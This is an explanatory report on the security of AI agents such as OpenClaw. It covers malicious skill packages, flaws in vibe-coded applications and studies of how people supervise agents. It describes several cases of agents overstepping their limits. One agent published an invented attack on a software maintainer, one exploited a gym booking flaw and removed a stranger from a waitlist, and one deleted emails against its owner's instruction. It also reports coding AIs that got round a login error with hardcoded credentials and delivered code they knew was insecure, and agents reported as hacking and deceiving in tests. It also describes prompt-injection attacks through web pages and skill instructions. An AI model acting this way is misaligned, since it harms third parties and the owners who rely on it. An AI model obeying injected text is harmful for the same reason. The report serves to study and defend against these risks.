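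Criminals had already put malicious packages on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 packages on the marketplace at the time. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help with the search and checked each finding. He identified 341 malicious packages, or about 12%, of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious packages among more than 10,700. Their share had fallen to just under 8% because the marketplace as a whole was growing faster than the number of malicious packages.

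Attackers disguised most of the malicious packages as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube video summarisers. The professional-looking instructions required users to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Another 29 packages had names that were misspellings or variants of ClawHub, to catch people who mistyped it.

Two packages were harder to spot. They contained hundreds of lines of working code for searching a betting market, with one line in the middle that gave the attacker control of the computer. A user would have had to read and understand the code to find that line. Another package posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address. This was easy because OpenClaw kept those credentials in plain text.

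These counts cover the packages available, not how many people installed them. Koi sells protection against such packages, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But it published the full list of names, which others could check, and ClawHub changed its procedures after the February reports.

ClawHub had added VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how well the new procedures worked and, between February and May, found five malicious packages that were still available. Two delivered password-stealing software in much the same way as the packages Koi had reported months earlier. Another was built to evade the scanners. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts, and in June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen packages.

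The other two show why antivirus programs are not enough. One was presented as a financial adviser, but its instructions directed the agent to use links that earned the add-on's author a commission. The author could change the recommended products without touching the installed package. The second contained instructions for agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the author's wallet, so that the author could buy a new token cheaply before everyone else. In both cases the harm came largely from instructions in ordinary language. To catch it, a scanner would have to detect dishonest advice, which is much harder than recognising known malicious code.

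Five packages is far fewer than 824, and the checks probably stopped many of the cruder attacks. But Unit 42 didn't report what share of all packages were malicious, so its result can't be compared with Koi's 12% or 8%.

The network equipment company Cisco reportedly found that 26% of about 31,000 skill packages had at least one weakness. This figure should be treated as provisional. It also measures something different from Koi's figure, because a package can have a weakness without being malicious, such as when an honest author handles a password carelessly. And it covers about three times as many packages as ClawHub held in mid-February, so it can't describe that marketplace at that time.

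The official advice is to treat other people's packages as untrusted code and read them before use. This would have helped people spot the fake installation instructions, which were in plain sight, but it would not help most beginners find a single bad line in a long program. An owner who can't read code can still choose packages from known publishers, give the agent access to fewer accounts, or do without the package.

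### Is this just ordinary bad configuration?

People were leaving software open to the internet long before AI agents came into use. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. Around the start of 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that their owners had left open without a password, and demanded money for the data.

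The companies that found the exposed agents largely agree that the causes were familiar. SecurityScorecard told Infosecurity Magazine that security teams had seen "the same pattern" for years with cloud tools and other software. Koi had seen criminals use similar tricks with browser extensions and shared code libraries.

n8n, a similar product that links business applications and AI models through automated workflows, was even more exposed than OpenClaw. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 servers running n8n, more than twice the figure for OpenClaw. Among the n8n servers whose version was visible, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw, and the typical server was about four months out of date.

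Owners of much older software are no more diligent about updating it. Censys tracked servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product used by businesses. In a normal month, only about 1.9% of them upgraded. The rate rose to 38.4% after the announcement of a critical flaw, and 63% had upgraded by January, after reports that criminals were exploiting it. These servers presumably belonged to organisations with IT staff, so slow updates are not limited to amateurs with AI agents.

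The objection is therefore right about the causes. An exposed agent differs from an exposed camera or database mainly in what an intruder gets. From a database, an intruder gets its contents, and from a camera, its pictures and some computing power. An agent may have access to its owner's email, files, chat accounts and calendar, so one open page can expose all of them. SecurityScorecard advises thinking of each agent as an extra identity with its own access, much like a new employee.

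Like an agent, an n8n server keeps many keys in one place, because it stores the credentials for everything it connects. But an intruder on an n8n server has to work out what is there and how to use it, while an intruder who controls an agent can ask the agent to do both. Cruz didn't need to know where the Anthropic key was, because the agent found it. Ready-made agents can therefore reduce the skill needed to exploit an open system as well as to set one up. The actions an intruder requests also come from the owner's real accounts, which makes them hard to tell apart from the agent's normal work.

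The harm from an exposed copy depends on what its owner has connected to it. Many of the exposed copies were probably experiments on rented servers, with no email account or payment card attached. An intruder would still get the server and a key they could use to spend the owner's money, but that is closer to the harm from an exposed database. More worryingly, Cruz traced some instances to organisations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government, although an outside scan can't show what those agents were allowed to do.

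An agent can be attacked even when its control page is closed to strangers. In a demonstration that MITRE describes, the security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions on a web page. When an OpenClaw agent read the page, it ran a script that added further instructions to the text the agent would receive in future sessions. The attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server. Closing a database to strangers protects it fairly well, but an agent that reads email and web pages has to take in text from strangers to do its job.

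O'Reilly compared agents to the early web in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Browser makers took decades to develop rules that keep one website from interfering with another, and those rules are still imperfect. He expects that better permissions, isolation and auditing can make agents much safer, but that there will always be a trade-off between what an agent can do and how risky it is. He advises owners not to give an agent access to everything just because it is convenient.

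## Software built by people who do not read the code

Researchers found hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw partly because anyone can read its code. When someone has an AI write a new program, perhaps nobody has read any of the code. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI and reading little or none of the resulting code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) explains that many people now use the term more loosely, for any programming done mainly in ordinary language. Professionals do this with coding agents, while people who can't program use conversational platforms such as Bolt and Replit.

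Vibe coding and ready-made software both reduce the skill a person needs, but a framework helps only if somebody has already written one that suits the job. Vibe coding lets a person with no programming skill create a new program, such as a booking site for one clinic or a new tool for their agent.

The AI also makes the security decisions. Someone who asks for a site where customers can log in and see their orders hasn't said how to store the passwords or how to stop one customer from opening another's orders. If the AI doesn't restrict who can open an order, the site still works for everyone who looks only at their own, so the owner sees nothing wrong. A programmer could find the mistake in the code, but an owner who can't read code has to trust it or ask someone else.

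Even among people who can program, AI now often writes nearly all the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their work with coding agents. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the saved code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Many of these developers still corrected the agent in detail, so a high share of AI-written code doesn't prove that nobody checked it.

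### Moltbook's open database

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. He said on X that he had a vision for the architecture and AI built it, and that he "didn't write a single line of code".

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. Websites that use Supabase usually contain a key that any visitor can find. This is safe if the owner has set rules for which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's database had no such rules. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site. The key gave them administrator access to the database.

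They could read the login keys of 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone with an agent's login key could post under its name. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, so far fewer people than agents were affected. Gal Nagli of Wiz said that Moltbook had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script (Fortune, 2026).

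Visitors could also edit any post. This was potentially more serious than the leak, because thousands of agents read Moltbook and an attacker could have hidden instructions for them in a popular post. A stolen login key gave control only of an agent's Moltbook account, but an agent that followed hidden instructions could have misused its access to its owner's email or files.

Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the open OpenClaw control pages a few days earlier, discovered the problem independently. 404 Media broke the story on 31 January, and Gizmodo reported that O'Reilly had found the keys of every agent on the platform. Wiz told Moltbook about the flaw at 22:06 UTC that evening, and the first fix followed at 23:29. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts. After that fix, it found that more of the database was open. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00, just under three hours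 after Wiz's first report.

The quick repair suggests the missing rules were easy to add once somebody pointed them out. But the repair took several rounds of specialist help, which an obscure website is unlikely to get. Wiz reports no criminal use of the database, though the site had been online for only about three days.

Experienced programmers leave databases open too, so Moltbook alone can't show that vibe coding was to blame. But the public catalogue of software flaws already had a 2025 entry for the same kind of missing rules on sites built with Lovable, a service where users create applications by chatting with an AI.

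### An audit of 200 applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for such flaws systematically. They searched GitHub for traces of Lovable and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found 74,800 projects. They removed those that were very small, very large, poorly documented or meant as tutorials, which left 38,078. They then kept only those that an AI had started and in which it had made at least 90% of the recorded changes and written at least 90% of the lines.

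This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them for the web. The typical one had about 8,000 lines of code, and just over eight days passed between its first and last recorded changes. That leaves little time for careful review, although the records don't show how much of the code the developer read.

The researchers found 984 web applications that were online and picked 200 of them at random. They then searched for flaws in four steps:

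1. Two AI agents audited every application, each with two different sets of security instructions. The resulting 800 reports listed 11,150 possible flaws.
2. The researchers merged duplicates with AI help and removed flaws that an AI had not introduced, leaving 2,125.
3. Another agent checked whether an attacker could really exploit each flaw, partly through harmless tests on the live site. It ruled out all but 1,287.
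4. Two of the researchers reviewed the rest by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

These flaws affected 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%, and the typical affected application had six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws as critical or high in severity. The most common type, broken access control, lets people see or do things reserved for someone else and appeared in 64% of the applications. One of these applications, a live platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information and had another flaw that let an attacker take over the server.

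The manual review makes it unlikely that many of the 1,186 were false alarms. Two outside experts also examined 20 applications without seeing the results and found no flaws that the audit had missed.

The audit's main limitation is that it has no matched sample of human-written applications, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Deng and colleagues cite OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, which reports that broken access control affects 3.74% of applications. But they warn against comparing this directly with their own 64%, because the two figures cover different applications and come from different methods. Four separate AI reviews of each application may find much more than an ordinary scan.

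The sample also includes only code that its owners had published on GitHub, and the 200 audited applications were websites rather than agents. People who vibe-code an agent leave similar decisions to the AI, including who may give the agent orders, so similar flaws seem likely in agents, but the audit did not measure how common they are there.

### How the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues traced each flaw through its project's history and identified three types of cause. They attributed 63.4% of the flaws to "knowledge defects", meaning that the AI or the user did not recognise a security requirement. Usually the user had not mentioned the requirement, such as letting customers see only their own orders, and the AI had not supplied it. Sometimes the user asked for something unsafe. In one project, the AI followed instructions to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which just shifts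 each character by a fixed amount, and then publish the result.

Another 23.1% were "objective defects", in which the AI prioritized making the program work over making it secure. In one project, the AI got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code.

The remaining 13.5% were "memory defects", in which the AI failed to carry a security measure through the whole project. One application checked for a key on its new functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. In another, the AI left a note in the code to add the password check later, but nobody added it, and the live site logged people in without checking their passwords. An owner who read the code would probably have noticed this defect, since the note was in plain English.

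### Better models, frameworks and requests

The researchers also tested what would have prevented these flaws. They chose 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an AI to add the same feature again. They did this three times per flaw under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The baseline was a standard agent framework with GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model at the time, and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. The other seven conditions each changed one part of this setup.

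| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Framework with a security skill package | 11.9% |
| Request for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request that the AI review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

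Going from the weakest model to the middle one helped a lot, but the strongest was no better than the middle one. The two best remedies each cut the rate by more than half, and one of them was just a short phrase in the request. Detailed technical instructions made security much worse. The researchers attribute this to the AI following the instructions more literally and using less of its own judgement about security. A novice who copies an expert's style of request may therefore get a less secure program than one who asks in plain words.

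The baseline result does not mean that a newer AI avoids three quarters of all flaws. The researchers selected flaws that had happened once, and an AI can produce different code each time it gets the same request. In 22% of cases, three identical runs did not all have the same outcome. The researchers also checked each run only for the original flaw or a similar one, so an AI could avoid those and still introduce a different kind.

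In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the AI had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw, which is little help to an owner who doesn't read the code. Deng and colleagues suggest that the software should refuse to finish until the AI has dealt with the risk.

Adding security requirements to a request can also help. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application when the request included that paragraph, and the effect was similar for both tools. Serious problems in the code the AI itself had written fell by nearly half.

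However, the paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on. It included instructions to add secure logins and password storage, and the AI sometimes added these even to applications that had no users to log in. As a result, the applications had more serious known flaws in outside packages, which somebody has to keep updating. Andročec counted flaws reported by scanners without confirming that an attacker could exploit them, so these results are weaker evidence than the manually checked flaws in the audit.

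These remedies require very little skill. An owner can paste in a paragraph without understanding it, and a company that makes coding tools could include one by default. But owners who add it themselves must know they need it.

### Professionals forget to ask as well

People who know about security may still not ask an AI for secure code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI, then watched 14 of them work on a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task descriptions deliberately left out security requirements, and none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, even though they had just been discussing it.

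Only two engineers noticed security problems that the task did not mention. One saw that the AI's code let any user change another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it listed some the engineer had not thought of. One of the two had started work before AI tools were widely available and the other while they were spreading, and more experienced colleagues missed similar problems. Specific security knowledge and a habit of checking seemed to matter more than years in the job.

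The engineers disagreed about whether AI was making them less careful. One admitted to becoming lazy and no longer reading the code line by line, while others had developed precautions such as limiting what the agent could change. Bappy and colleagues conclude that engineers' attention to security has shifted from writing code to reviewing it, when they are also under pressure to finish. This is a plausible reading of the interviews, but the study had no group working without AI, and 15 people are too few to establish a general trend. The setting may also have made people less careful, since one participant said the result was good enough for a research exercise but would not have been at work.

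If this shift is real, it affects novices most. A professional who leaves security out of the request may still catch the problem when reviewing the code, which someone who can't read code is unable to do.

### Would the same person have done worse alone?

A defender of vibe coding could reply that novices have always written insecure software. An AI's training at least covers the need to protect passwords, so its code may be safer than what the same person would have written without it.

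The closest controlled test is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hired 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build the login and link-management functions of a small website. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers then scored the security of each working program from 0 to 5.

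The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences favoured AI but were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. The gap was wider among developers with no security experience, who averaged 1.80, 2.12 and 2.68, but each of those averages comes from only 17 to 20 people, so they are weak evidence.

AI seemed to help most with well-known problems. About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those written with it. Nearly all programs in every group were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into making changes. More experienced programmers tended to score better, and the researchers concluded that Gemini could not fully replace experience.

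Every participant had at least a year of programming experience, and the researchers had told them all to pay attention to security. The trial therefore supports the defender's argument as it applies to inexperienced programmers, but provides little evidence about people who can't program.

Other comparisons conflict. Baumann and colleagues found about 3.8 times as many security problems per line in vibe-coded work as in human-written code, but the two sets of code may not have been written for the same tasks. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares AI code with matched human code and finds that the security differences depend on the programming language. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, attribute some of the contradictions to tests that gave the people and the AI different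 instructions or numbers of attempts.

Research on AI-generated code for non-experts usually doesn't compare it with code that non-experts write themselves. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that every script from three AI platforms contained security flaws when the requests imitated those of non-experts. A novice's own scripts might have been just as insecure, or might never have worked.

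That last possibility weakens the defender's argument. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks, one with GitHub's Copilot assistant and one without. In the harder task, which involved accessing a Gmail account, 10 of the 22 people without Copilot produced a working program, compared with 20 of the 22 with it. None of the programs in either group was fully secure, but most developers believed theirs were. Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that worked, although it did not make the typical program significantly less secure.

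This effect should be much larger for people who can't program, because without AI most of them would have built nothing, hired a developer or used a ready-made service. An AI-written online shop may well be safer than one its owner would have written alone, but less safe than one on an established shopping platform. None of these trials included people with no programming experience, or compared vibe-coded software with the products such people would otherwise have used.

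## How closely people supervise the agents they run

People need to check an agent while it works as well as afterwards. A command can delete files or send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the finished code, so even someone who reads every line could miss it. Supervising actions also seems to take less skill than reading code, since anyone who looks can see that an agent is about to email the landlord. But people who know enough to notice a harmful action may not be looking, and those with more technical skill don't necessarily look more carefully.

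### Developers who read the code but not the requests

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading files that hold secrets, changing live systems and connecting to the internet.

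About half of the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it is hard to predict how carefully a developer checks an agent's requests from how carefully they review code.

The developers were most careful with sensitive files. Only 21% often approved requests to read them without looking closely, while 36% did so for access to the internet and connected tools. But internet access is not obviously safer to approve, because prompt injections can arrive over the internet and stolen data can leave over it.

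Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) less often approved four of the most sensitive types of action without review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas people reviewing a request to run a command have to predict its effect.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. How much freedom an agent got depended far more on the developer, which explained 27.6% of the variation, than on the type of activity, such as documentation or security work, which explained 2.1%.

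Nearly three quarters of the developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Surprisingly, 70% of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or halt operations, also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did.

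### Who answered, and why the link may not be a cause

Wu and colleagues recruited developers in August and September 2026 through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. They received 583 submissions and discarded about 65% of them:

1. They removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, ineligible or otherwise unusable, including five that identified themselves as bots.
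2. They removed another 251, all from the social media group, that took less than 13 minutes. The survey should have taken 20 to 30.
3. They read 38 suspicious responses by hand and removed seven. One contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

Because each valid response could earn $6, this screening probably caught many fake ones, but it may also have removed some honest people who answered quickly. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, although in the social media group alone, some estimates about incident awareness were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

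The 203 respondents are not a representative sample. They volunteered, most lived in the United States, and the survey left out anyone who had stopped using agents. They also described their own behaviour, which people often make sound better than it is. But approving an action without close review can be reasonable if the action is familiar and harmless. Some developers may also have used their settings to approve safe actions in advance, which the survey did not ask about.

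Heavy use of agents seems to explain little of the link between knowing about incidents and approving actions carelessly. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but Wu and colleagues found nearly the same association after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of approving without close review were 3.0 times as high among developers who knew about incidents before the adjustment and 2.8 times as high after it. Workload or the type of task could also affect both answers, but the study did not measure either.

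The cause could also run the other way, because a developer who approves requests carelessly is more likely to have an incident of their own and so to know about one. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first. People who know the risks may also prefer to watch the agent work instead of studying each request, since 57% of all the developers said they watched its output and stepped in when needed.

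The survey gives reason to doubt that knowing about the danger is enough to make people careful, but it does not show that warnings make them careless.

### Experienced users approve automatically and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of Claude Code sessions, so it doesn't rely on people describing their own behaviour. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

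Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. When Anthropic collected these records, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so new users had little reason to interrupt. As they gained experience, they let the agent work and stepped in when something went wrong. This explanation fits both trends, as well as the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who watched the output. But the records don't show that this later style is as safe as approving each action.

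People mostly interrupted to get better work out of the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate category for that.

"Experienced" means only that someone had used the product many times. People who ran into problems early on may have stopped using it, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. Harder tasks could also explain some of the extra interruptions.

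Interrupting an agent works only if its owner notices in time or can reverse the damage. Software is a favourable case because developers can usually test and undo changes before releasing them, whereas a sent email can't be taken back. Anthropic had a model classify almost a million actions that customers' agents took through its public interface, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Even at that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions would take about eight that nobody can undo.

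People who understand the subject of a task get clearly better results from agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

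These ratings measure success, however, and an agent can succeed at a task while exposing its owner's passwords. An expert's instruction also set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's, so an expert who checked in only between instructions had more than twice as much to check.

### Why approval requests lose their effect

The approval requests themselves are part of the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, though this alone proves little because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently read and object to some of what it shows them.

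In a more direct test that Anthropic also reports, a research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

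Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and may be more careful when they are. But the stakes were equally low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why people caught fewer dangerous commands later.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of software practitioners, reports similar findings. How closely people watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. None of these is a technical skill, and long experience without an accident can increase trust whether or not the agent is reliable.

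By June 2026, 62% of people who ran Claude Code from the command line had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

An owner can also limit in advance what an agent can reach. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines posts by OpenClaw users and finds that they decided what it could access when they installed it, not task by task. One of them put it on a rented server "to avoid it having access to my files". Setting such a limit takes some technical skill, but only once, and the limit still works when the owner's attention has faded after many requests. But it protects only what the owner thought to protect, as one of the best-documented incidents of 2026 shows.

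### The agent that attacked a maintainer in print

Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, closed the submission because the project requires a human who can show they understand the change.

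*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is Shambaugh's own account of the agent's response. The agent looked up his past contributions and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". The post presented invented details as facts.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and a follow-up post on The Shamblog quotes their statement. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog frequently about its work, but gave it very little guidance after that. When it reported that somebody had mentioned it or commented on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

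The agent also had a text file describing its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but it also included instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information. Nothing in it called for an attack on anyone. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared, and the agent may have written some of the lines itself, since it could edit the file.

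The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still post on GitHub and on its own website without approval. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing, which would have made it harder for any of those companies to notice a problem.

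Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He worried that a future employer's AI might find the post and believe it, but he reported no lasting damage. He had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he recognised that the author was an AI agent, which another target might not do. The operator says they responded to the criticism by telling the agent to "act more professional". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

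The agent may not have acted alone. Activity records published by The Shamblog show that it worked day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in. The records are good evidence that an agent was running, but they don't rule out a message from the operator. The operator denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but has an obvious reason to deny it. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without being told to, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are guesses by someone who is well informed but, as the victim, may not be impartial.

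The Decoder reports that the operator apologised and called the project a "social experiment". Nobody knows what they do for a living, but a beginner would have struggled to isolate an agent, connect it to models from several providers and automate its work on GitHub. The operator had enough skill to supervise the agent but chose not to, because they wanted to see what it would do on its own.

### The gym booking

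On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent running one of Anthropic's Claude models to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed (ABC's account, retold in Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*).

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him up. The system did not check whether customers were cancelling their own places. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. It then told him, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". Andrew asked it to undo this, but it could not put that person back.

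The published accounts don't describe Andrew's permission settings, but the agent could evidently change bookings without asking him again. His first request was ordinary, but his second was harder to satisfy fairly, because a person on a waiting list normally moves up only when somebody ahead drops out. A human assistant would probably have phoned the gym or told him to wait.

ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, used the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review the agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other people. But most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk, and Andrew had no way of knowing about the flaw in the gym's software that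 created the risk.

Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Many people were sceptical of his story for that reason. ASD's notice summarises the ABC's report without independently confirming it, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. The story therefore rests largely on Andrew's account and his messages with the agent.

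If the account is accurate, his knowledge helped him understand afterward what had happened. He had the agent write to the software company about the flaw, which a novice might not have thought to do. Engadget quotes him as calling the episode a "warning signal to use it responsibly".

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that this could happen with any agent framework and that the newest models from leading companies usually refuse to behave this way. He has an interest in defending his software, but his point is reasonable, because the idea of removing another customer came from the model, while the framework gave the agent access to the booking system.

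### An inbox and a dating profile

Summer Yue, whose agent deleted old emails after losing her instruction to wait, is an even clearer example of an expert owner. Fortune (2026) identifies her as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", so her job is to make AI do what people intend. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked successfully on a test inbox for weeks before it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

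Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when somebody asked the director whether the incident had been a deliberate test, she called it a "rookie mistake". Her instruction was sensible, but she gave it in the conversation, where it could get lost, instead of in a permission setting that the software would have enforced. The weeks of testing were also sensible, but the test inbox was too small to cause the failure, so the testing gave her more reason to trust the agent without revealing the problem.

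The agent that made a dating profile for Jack Luo did much less harm. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Luo as a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California. He wanted to see what OpenClaw could do, so he told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent created a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates.

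Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile did not show who he really was. He had no matches by the time of the report. An academic quoted in the article says the site let agents swipe, match, send messages and tip, but the article does not describe Luo's permission settings. His instruction was loose enough to cover a dating site, though he had not expected one. In the same article, the AI researcher David Krueger asks whether an agent in such cases misbehaves because of bad design or because its user told it to. Luo's case seems to fall between the two, since he set no limit and the agent did not check with him before describing him to strangers.

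### Does expertise protect?

Lack of skill does not explain these failures. Yue studies AI alignment, Andrew works in the AI industry, Luo studies computer science, and MJ Rathbun's operator could set up an isolated machine. AI companies have had similar problems, though few organisations have more expertise in running agents. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the gym case among a series of disclosures about agents that resorted to hacking and deception in the companies' own tests. Information Age reports that a Meta model hacked another company during testing because a configuration mistake had given it internet access.

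Expertise seems to help most before and after an agent runs. It helped MJ Rathbun's operator keep the agent away from personal data, and it helped Andrew understand and report the flaw. While the agent is working, the owner also has to pay attention, and even experts get tired, busy and overconfident. Someone well above the safety floor can still approve a dangerous command without reading it. The engineers made a similar mistake when they left security out of their first request to an AI, just after discussing it with Bappy and colleagues.

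In all four cases, the agent did something that affected other people or that the owner could not easily undo: it published a post, cancelled a stranger's place, deleted emails or created a public profile. A compulsory approval step for such actions would have given the owner a chance to refuse, whatever their skill. But the paid testers approved many dangerous commands, so the requests would have to be rare and easy to understand. Far more people would stop at a request to remove another customer from a waiting list than at the line of code that does it. Wu and colleagues recommend letting low-risk actions go ahead, asking about risky ones, forbidding some entirely, and showing beforehand what each action will change.

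These incidents still can't show that experts are as likely to have accidents as novices. Experts are more likely to publish what went wrong, because they can work out what happened and have an audience that wants to know. Yue's story spread because of her job. If a novice's agent deletes 200 emails, the owner may never find out why, and few journalists would write about it.

Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same months, or how many of their owners were experts. The early users of OpenClaw seem to have been mostly technical people, so most early accidents would involve technical people even if skill reduced the risk. If 90% of owners were technical and each was half as likely as a novice to have an accident, technical owners would still account for more than four fifths of accidents.

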